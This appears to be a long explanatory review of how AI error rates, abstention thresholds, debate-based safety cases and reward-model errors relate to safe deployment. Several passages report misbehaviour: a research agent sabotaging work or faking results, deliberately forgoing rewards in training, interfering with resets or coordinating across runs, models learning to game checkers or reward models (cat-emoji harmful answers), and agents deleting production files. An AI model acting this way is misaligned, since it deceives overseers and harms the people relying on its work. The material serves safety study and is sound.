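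They split selective risk into parts. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate without abstention and c the coverage. Let A be the net number of answers that training corrects, as a share of answers given, and let D be the share of abstentions on questions that the original model got wrong. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c.

For the company's model, r₀/c is 0.2/0.6, or 0.333. Thresholding doesn't change any answers, so A is zero. D is 188/400, or 0.47, and multiplying it by 0.4/0.6 gives 0.313. Subtracting this from 0.333 leaves 0.02, the same 2% as before. A method can therefore reduce risk either by answering better (a higher A) or by choosing better when to abstain (a higher D).

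Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that rewards a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6% when the original model simply abstained whenever its sampled answers agreed too little. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk because it answered better, with an average A of about 5 percentage points.

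This suggested the simpler approach of training the model only for accuracy, then using a probe to decide which answers to show. The table compares this approach with three methods that train models to abstain, including R-Tuning, which uses example answers, and UCPO, which uses reinforcement learning. Each row gives average selective risks at the named method's coverage.

| Abstention method | Its own risk | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
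|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The advantage over TruthRL is small. Across three versions of TruthRL, the simpler approach had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. This difference came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where the gap was 5 points. TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models.

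A threshold is much easier to adjust, though, because a developer can use it to choose any coverage without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards for abstaining ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, its coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on the larger Qwen3-14B. For a confidence threshold τ, they gave a right answer a score of 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention zero. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − τ, so the model should answer when p is above τ, as in Chow's rule.

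They first used reinforcement learning to teach the model this choice. They compared three changes to the training in 12 runs, and none gave a clear improvement. One difficulty is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If every response attempts an answer, raising τ lowers all their scores equally, so the comparison gives the model no reason to abstain more.

They then left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers, marked right or wrong. On 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector's average coverage was 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for the model's own recalibrated self-check. Selective risk was 14.5%, down from 23.0%. Most of the extra coverage came at a threshold of 85%, where the self-check had accepted only two answers. The two approaches had different training budgets, so the result doesn't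 show that reinforcement learning can't work.

### Why models guess

Most benchmarks give models no reason to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. On a benchmark scored this way, a random date would still have about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

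Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues looked at gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below an answer with false details. On such tests, a model that guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers will favor guessing if they choose and train models to do well on them. A few extra tests for false statements won't change this while the main rankings still reward guessing.

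They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer would score 1, abstaining would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a target of 90%, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. Terven and colleagues' scoring is the same rule with every score multiplied by 1 − t.

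Better grading removes an incentive to guess, but a model must still identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. When Terven and colleagues simply gave the original Qwen3-14B the scoring threshold, it answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. Fabricated answers also have other causes. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

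Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and reports the share on which the model guessed instead of abstaining. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. It differs from selective risk, which is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If a model gets 90% of questions right and guesses on 60% of the rest, its hallucination rate is 60%, but its selective risk is about 6%. If another model gets 30% right and guesses on 5% of the rest, its hallucination rate is only 5%, but its selective risk is about 10%. A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer therefore needs the model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate.

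### When the inputs change

A threshold can stop working when the mix of questions changes. Suppose 500 of the company's 600 accepted answers were to routine questions and included 2 errors, while the other 100 were to unusual questions and included 10. If unusual questions later make up half of the accepted answers, the selective risk rises from 2% to 5.2%, even though the model and the threshold are the same. Salem and colleagues found that their single thresholds often failed this way when they tested models on a harder mix of questions.

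The same score can also mean something different on a different dataset. Terven and colleagues applied a selector they had trained on TriviaQA to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. At a threshold of 65%, its selective risk was 16.2% on TriviaQA but 45.7% on NQ-Open, well above the 35% the threshold was supposed to allow. Averaged over both thresholds, the system scored worse on NQ-Open than one that always abstained.

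Some of this may be a grading problem, since the automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. In a reviewed sample of 150 responses, 40 marked wrong were right, about half of them from each set of questions. After these corrections, on NQ-Open it was unclear whether the system did better or worse than always abstaining.

The selector's average coverage fell from about 31% to 10% on the new questions. An operator could notice that drop without any labels, but would need labelled answers to find out that the selector was still answering too many questions.

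A score can keep ranking answers well even when its threshold no longer works. On NQ-Open, the selector still had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the model's self-check. A probe that Davidov and colleagues trained on grade-school mathematics worked almost as well on competition problems as one trained on those problems. A developer may therefore be able to keep the score and set a new threshold, but this takes labelled examples of the new inputs.

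### Better on average, worse for some

Selective prediction can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes models that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It may then confidently miss the condition in patients without one, who are most likely to be undiagnosed.

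Suppose such a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 860 right. Of these X-rays, 100 show fluid but no tube, and the model gets 50 of them right. If it abstains when its confidence is low, it answers for 700 of the other X-rays, with 14 errors, and for 40 from the group without tubes, with 30 errors. Overall accuracy rises from 86% to 94%, but accuracy in the group without tubes falls from 50% to 25%. It falls because the model had low confidence in most of its correct answers for this group and high confidence in most of its wrong ones.

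Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. The system abstains on the cases with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, abstaining more often raises the group's accuracy. If the curve is centred below zero, the confident answers are mostly wrong, and abstaining more often lowers the group's accuracy.

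Researchers tested models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models were known to rely on misleading clues. On all five, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more. But on one dataset, which involved identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily. On another, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy improved in every group, but the gap between groups grew. When the model answered only half of the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

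Training the models to perform about equally well in every group before any abstention largely fixed the problem, and selection then helped all the groups. But this requires group labels for the training data, which developers don't always have.

Salem and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each group in 2026. These can limit the error rate in a difficult group, but often because the model answers far fewer of that group's questions. Davidov and colleagues warn that some people could get worse service if abstention rates differ between groups of users. A hospital could meet the same error target for every group of patients and still leave one group waiting much longer, because the model sends most of that group's X-rays to a doctor.

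## When an average error rate is enough for deployment

A system that abstains when it's unsure will still give some wrong answers, and its owner usually can't tell which ones. For some uses this hardly matters. A shop can let an AI model decide on small refunds if it gets 99% of them right, because no single refund costs much and the shop can correct the model later. In other uses, one wrong decision can do permanent damage.

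### The low-stakes setting

The refunds fit what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where only average behaviour matters. In *Low stakes alignment*, he averages behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. The setting rules out serious mistakes, and it also requires that the AI systems cannot corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people before retraining changes their behaviour.

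The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, assuming that every later decision is a good one.
- k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. By the time the model makes decision t + k, it has learned from everything up to decision t.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is for the model's total loss to exceed that of a similarly capable aligned model, one that does what people want, by at most a constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop at most $20, the shop updates its model after every 10 decisions, and the constant is 1. The bound is then as follows.

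| Decisions | Bound on total loss | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $200,000 | $0.20 |
| 100,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $0.02 |

The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss shrinks towards zero. The bound depends heavily on the delay. If the shop updated its model only after every 1,000 decisions, the bound for a million decisions would be $20 million, which is what the shop would lose if every decision were wrong.

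### Why retraining can handle new inputs

Christiano's argument starts by assuming a perfect measure of how good each output is. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of giving output y at step t and then having an aligned model make every later decision. Now take a history in which the aligned model made all the decisions, and replace them one at a time, starting with the first, by what the real model did. Each replacement changes the value by the cost of one decision. After T replacements, the total loss is

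Σ ( U_t(aligned output) − U_t(actual output) ), summed over all T decisions.

A long-run problem has become a sum of single-decision losses, and training can work on those directly.

The √T comes from online learning, the theory of models that learn while in use. A standard method, gradient descent, adjusts a model's parameters after each decision by a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Let D be the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, G the steepest slope of the loss, and η the step size. If the loss is convex, which means bowl-shaped, then

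regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where regret is the gap between the model's total loss and that of the best fixed parameters. Larger steps reduce the first term because the model reaches good parameters sooner. They increase the second because the model overreacts to each example. The best compromise, η = D/(G√T), gives a regret of at most DG√T.

This proof doesn't require the inputs to come from a fixed distribution. If the shop starts selling furniture and the model handles furniture refunds badly at first, it will learn from its mistakes and improve. A confidence threshold set on last year's questions can't adjust this way. The shop can afford the wrong refunds made while the model learns because each one costs little.

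Neural networks are not convex, so the proof doesn't apply to them, though the bound is still a reasonable expectation. Christiano argues that when training misses the best parameters, aligned and unaligned models both perform worse, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory way of aligning AI would already require showing that an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments Christiano knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) still lists online learning among the promising ways to keep a model's performance up when inputs change.

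Even a proven limit on a model's total errors would allow long runs of them. In the online discussion *"Max out the regret during training" is extremely infeasible*, one participant notes that a model 1,000 errors below its limit could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding it. So asking it the same question several times wouldn't make a right answer likely. The reply is that 1,001 attempts would guarantee one good result and might still be a tiny fraction of training. That may suit a developer, but it wouldn't help someone like Bob, who wants to ask once.

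Assuming a perfect measure is also unrealistic. The best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years, so Christiano only asks that the model do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what is known at the time. If the measure has a systematic fault, retraining will teach the model that fault.

### Small harms that add up

Low-stakes decisions can still lead to a catastrophe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can gradually get worse without any single step that anyone would recognise as harmful. In an interview with Filan, Christiano compared the result to a person who is very rich on paper and keeps giving instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens, and the person can't find out why or who is responsible.

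Retraining doesn't prevent this because it corrects only the harms that the training signal detects. The low-stakes assumption rules out sudden, irreversible failures, but judging outputs well remains a problem.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline one that relies on the share of wrong outputs staying below a limit. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

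The example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The worry is that it might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the model answers staff questions but can't run code. It would need its own safety argument because it could still mislead or manipulate people.

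The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, at most a share ε′ of the agent's outputs are wrong.
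3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about reaching equilibrium has a major gap. A model could deliberately avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. To rule this out, developers need robust evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get it.

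To argue for the limit on errors, they compare debate with an ideal process that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each line. A real debate follows only one line, but that line gives evidence about the result of the full process, much as a single game of Go between strong players gives evidence about which moves were best. This fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. They hoped a new form of debate would solve this, provided small changes in the probabilities of individual claims don't change the final result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since presented a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is best whatever the other side does.

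Another difficulty is that the safety case uses an AI model to simulate human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved people's judgements but didn't help weaker AI judges in the same way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate made models less likely to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It leaves tasks that can't be checked automatically, where debate would be most valuable, for later work.

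The claim about deployment uses Christiano's argument. Debates assess every action the agent takes, and the company retrains the model on the results every k steps. Buhl and colleagues give the total loss as

O( ρk√T + ρε′T ).

The added term covers errors that remain even after training has worked as intended, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong in a way that the shop's training signal doesn't detect, and each of these costs the full $20. Over a million refunds, these errors cost $200,000, the same as the bound on the cost of learning. Over 100 million, they cost $20 million, which is ten times the bound for that many refunds.

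### How many errors would cause a disaster

The fourth claim requires a link between an error rate and an outcome. Because Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the training signal fails or what the resulting errors would do, they assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. They define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and argue that the agent can't take that many in one run.

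Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad on average. The expected number of bad actions is 20, and if they occur independently, the actual number will usually be within about 9 of 20. The table shows how often a run would reach different values of Z, and how many runs would do so in a year if the company completed two a day.

| Z | Chance per run of at least Z bad actions | Expected number of such runs per year |
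|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 387 |
| 30 | 2.1% | 16 |
| 40 | 0.005% | 0.04 |

So Z has to be well above 20, and how far above depends on the number of runs. A company that looked only at the average might think a Z of 30 left a comfortable margin.

Nobody can measure Z directly. Experts have to estimate it by working through the ways sabotage could succeed. Z can also change during deployment, since further training might make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what should count as an action. If each command counts, sabotage might take dozens of bad ones. If each experiment counts, a run might contain only 50 actions, and one faked experiment could be enough. At a 1% error rate, such runs would average half an error each, but about 39% of them would contain at least one.

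The calculation also requires each run to be isolated. If the errors from five runs could combine, the agent would have about 100 bad actions available, more than a Z of 40. Resetting the data centre is supposed to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the agent in different runs might also make matching choices without communicating, because they are the same model.

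To raise Z, the company checks the final paper more thoroughly than the individual actions. It trains a version of the model as a checker, holds n debates about whether the paper contains false claims, and uses the paper only if it passes all n. A saboteur would then need a flaw that gets past every debate.

### When errors occur together

The figures in the table assume independence, and an average error rate can't show whether that's true. Suppose the agent's error rate is 0.5% in 19 runs out of 20, but in the other an early misunderstanding raises it to 10.5%. The average is still 1%, but the bad runs contain about 210 errors each, so around 5% of all runs exceed a Z of 40. That is some 36 runs a year, about a thousand times as many as under independence.

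It doesn't take much correlation to do this. In this example, the correlation between errors on any two actions in the same run is only about 0.05. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts n results with an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors in a run of 2,000 actions have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the error rate varies from run to run about as much as it would if each run had only 20 independent actions. An auditor can detect this correlation by counting errors separately for each run, but would miss it by pooling all the actions into one rate.

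Real AI systems often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

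Choosing more accurate models may not reduce the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and those that share a developer or base architecture. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

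This weakens the repeated check of the final paper, since the same checker takes part in every debate. If one debate misses 10% of false papers, three independent debates would all miss only 0.1%. But if half of the papers that one debate misses have a kind of flaw that the checker can never detect, at least 5% of false papers will pass however many debates the company holds. Repetition reduces only the checker's random mistakes, and under the worst-case assumption, a saboteur's errors would be of the kind it can never detect.

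The same problem affects people who combine several pieces of evidence about safety. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if a new model is safe than if it is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten independent results would favour safety by a factor of 1,024. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption about how AI models work, the true factor could be as low as 2, even if every paper is correct on its own terms. They add that existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain claims that depend on each other.

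### Decisions that can't be undone

Most results in online learning assume that a model can recover from any mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that a model can make arbitrarily many serious mistakes even as its average loss shrinks. Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, an error rate of 0.1%. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

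Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up losses. Their agent can't learn by trial and error, but it can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case unless it keeps asking at a constant rate.

Two further assumptions give a better result. The first is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The second, local generalization, is that the mentor's action in a similar situation x′ is nearly as safe in the current situation x. The loss in safety is at most L × ‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. The agent can then ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar and otherwise copy what the mentor did in a similar one. Over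 time, the share of decisions on which it asks for help and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the guarantee to agents that also have to earn rewards.

For a language model, it's hard to define "similar" well enough to use this result, since two nearly identical commands can have very different effects. The mentor also has to be good, because the agent does only about as well as the mentor would.

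Whether a mistake is reversible often depends more on the deployment than on the model. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. If there had been a separate copy that the agent couldn't reach, the same error would have caused little more than a delay. Backups, spending limits and waiting periods reduce ρ without making the model more accurate.

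Speed also matters because k counts decisions, not hours. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted files at that speed. At that rate, an agent retrained every hour could delete about 1.7 million files between updates.

### Outputs that depend on one another

An average error rate over small outputs can also mislead when the outputs have to work together. One wrong character can stop a program from running. If a model writes 1,000 characters and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In Christiano's terms, a single character is then a high-stakes decision within the program, because ρ is the value of the whole program. If the developer instead treats the program as one decision and tests it before use, the stakes may be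 low again, but the relevant error rate is then the share of programs that fail.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct itself, it finishes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so a small gain in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

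Their experiments show why the independence assumption can be too optimistic. Models had to keep a running total, looking up one number at each step. Most were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of one group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching step 15 without an error. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering were largely free of it. One of those, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. A developer using such a model can worry less about one error leading to others, though a misunderstanding shared across steps can still affect a whole task.

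### Slow feedback

Retraining depends on finding out soon enough which decisions were wrong. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans a month and learns two years after each loan whether the borrower has failed to repay. By the time it can retrain on the first month's results, it will have made about 240,000 more loans. Even if each loan is small, ρk, the damage the model can do before anyone corrects it, is substantial.

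The lender could use an earlier signal, such as missed payments in the first three months. This reduces the delay, but the model will learn to avoid early missed payments, which may not be the same as avoiding defaults. Similarly, debate produces a verdict on a research paper within hours, but the real test might be whether other scientists can build on the paper years later.

In some cases, a real-world test is too dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues note that most sciences correct their errors through repeated testing, but an overly optimistic assessment of a powerful AI system could lead a company to release it before anyone notices the mistake. A low average error rate on past assessments would be little reassurance if there might be no chance to recover from a mistake in the next one.

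### Extending the argument to higher stakes

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument probably won't cover the most dangerous systems. They suggest that some very consequential work could still be low-stakes, such as using early human-level AI in careful conditions to research how to align its successors. Whether it is low-stakes depends on how the company uses the results. A mistake in one of many AI-written papers that staff will test and discuss may do little harm, but a single false paper may do serious harm if the company uses it to decide whether to release the next model.

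For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues propose moving some of the checking to before an action takes effect. The agent would generate several candidate actions, and a process like online training would keep the error rate among the candidates below ε. If there were three candidates, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad, all three would be bad only one time in a million. Correlated errors would make this much more common, and the system would still have to pick out a good candidate. Buhl and colleagues expect the approach to help keep the error rate stable, but think it would only partly address the danger from the remaining errors.

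They also hope to reuse the tools that the low-stakes argument requires. A method for finding situations where a model would behave badly could show whether the model is deliberately underperforming during training. It could also produce training examples that closely resemble deployment, so the model would encounter fewer unfamiliar situations there.

Finally, people may be better at spotting serious errors than trivial ones. The errors left after debate would then be mostly harmless, and the worst-case assumption would be much too pessimistic. This idea is plausible for obvious dangers, such as an attempt to copy the model out of the data centre, but less so for a subtle flaw in a safety experiment. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident in these ideas, and they don't think even the low-stakes argument is strong with the techniques available in 2025.

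## How selection and training seek out a judge's errors

Buhl and colleagues' idea of generating several candidate actions leaves open how a system would pick a good one. Developers often use a reward model for this, but its average accuracy can be a poor guide to which candidate gets picked. Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 possible replies to a question, 9,999 of them correctly, but gives one harmful reply the highest score. The model is 99.99% accurate on these replies. Choosing at random would produce the harmful reply once in 10,000 tries on average, but a system that chooses the top-scoring reply will produce it every time.

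### Choosing the best of many samples

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n replies to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Suppose each reply independently has a 0.001 chance of containing a flaw that the judge mistakes for excellence. The chance that at least one of the n replies has such a flaw is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Replies in the batch | Chance that at least one has the flaw |
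|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If the judge always scores a flawed reply above a sound one, the right-hand column is also the chance that the user gets a flawed reply. Drawing 1,000 replies instead of one, which was meant to improve the answer, makes the user about 630 times as likely to get a flawed reply.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula for the general case. Let u be the share of replies that score lower than a given reply, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of replies at that rank. The average quality of the chosen reply is then

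V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ shows how likely the winner is to come from each point in the ranking. With one reply, every rank is equally likely. With 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time, so a fault confined to that 1% can matter a great deal while barely changing the judge's average accuracy. Rarer faults matter less because a batch is less likely to contain an affected reply. If the judge overrates a share δ of replies, the chance that a batch of n contains one is at most nδ. For one reply in a million and a batch of 64, that limit is about 0.006%.

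Whether more samples eventually do harm depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. A reply with an extremely high score may be extremely good, or it may be ordinary with a large error in its score. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, very large ones are so rare that a higher score is always better evidence of quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are only somewhat rarer than large ones, an extreme score mostly reflects an error. The average quality of the chosen reply then falls back towards that of a random one. Normally distributed errors can do even more damage if they are larger for bad replies than for good ones, because the highest scores then go mostly to bad replies.

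Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 replies to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the one coding task, the top-scoring eighth of replies was worse than average. With the reward model Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with taking the first. The reward models' ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting the number of replies to choose from would help about as well as a measure of their top scores did. Low average accuracy is therefore a useful warning, at least with batches of this size.

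### When a small error allows a large regret

Unlike best-of-n selection, training changes the model, so replies that were once too rare for anyone to have checked the reward model on them can become common. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a reward model with a low average error can still lead to bad behaviour, which they call an error-regret mismatch.

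Let R be the true reward, R̂ the reward model's estimate, and D the distribution of situations and actions used to train the reward model. For a chatbot, a situation is a prompt and an action is a reply. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For chosen limits ε and L, D is safe if every reward model with

average over D of |R̂ − R| / range(R) ≤ ε

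leads to a regret below L when a policy maximises R̂. The range of R is the gap between its highest and lowest values.

Fluri and colleagues prove that if D includes every possible situation and action, some ε is small enough to make it safe. A sufficient condition is

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × range(J)/range(R) × min D × L.

Here J is a policy's total expected reward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and min D is the probability of the rarest situation–action pair in the training data. The condition depends on the rarest pair because an error there hardly affects the average. If a pair makes up a millionth of the data, the reward model can misjudge it by the full range of R and add only a millionth to its average error.

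The terms involving γ and the two ranges multiply to at most 1/√2. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. A chatbot has vastly more than a million possible replies, so its limit would be far lower. A better proof could improve the bound by at most a factor of √2.

D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and uses only situations and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model could then be accurate on everything else and overrate what this policy does. In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers, but its training data contains hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space. It could give such answers a high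 score without noticeably increasing its average error, and training could then teach the chatbot to write them.

Adding cat-emoji answers to the data would fix that case but might leave others. Suppose ε is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles with no answers in common. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one style must make up 1% or less of it. With enough such styles, every possible training distribution is unsafe.

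Developers usually add regularisation, a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from the original one. With the standard penalty, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × exp(R̂/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. For a reply with an original probability of one in a million to take up half of the new model's output, its score must exceed the others by about 13.8λ. The penalty therefore protects against small errors on rare replies. It can't rule out large ones, since the reward model may never have seen those replies in training.

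Fluri and colleagues prove that with regularisation, a small enough error normally guarantees lower regret than the original model's. They also prove that the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, remains unsafe if every prompt has some bad reply that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give. This condition probably holds for language models, which give almost all possible replies a tiny probability.

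This is a worst-case analysis, so a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model meets the error limit, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how much such mismatches explain the failures of real chatbots.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

A judge's random errors largely cancel out during training. Suppose a judge gives 1 point to each answer it accepts and 0 to each it rejects, but accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. If these mistakes are random, right answers earn 1 − a − b more points on average than wrong ones. When both fractions are 20%, the difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so training still favours right answers, but the signal is weaker.

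*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this kind of training. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But a different model's performance collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards. In another study, reversing the rewards of a random 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3 to 4.7 points.

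A judge's systematic errors depend on features of the answer, so a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract long decimals, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. With an accurate checker, the share of right answers reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly did the calculation properly, but accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write computer code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

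Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by comparing answers that contain the trigger with the model's other answers, using an accurate checker's marks. When the trigger is common, accuracy tends to stall if the answers containing it are better than the others, and collapses if they are worse. A rare trigger that appears in worse answers usually dies out before the model learns to exploit it.

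The checkers' initial error rates did not predict the outcome. One checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse results, probably because it pushed the model to err in the same direction every time.

Rejecting correct answers did less harm. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. A mistake that affects all answers equally may do no harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models performed almost as well when the ratings they learned from had a systematic shift.

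Human preference labels can have both kinds of error. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a reward model's training data. With 30% of the labels swapped, one reward model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly. But swapping only about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for better and worse replies. Razin and colleagues' result about score variance suggests that training with such a reward model would be slow, even if its accuracy looked acceptable.

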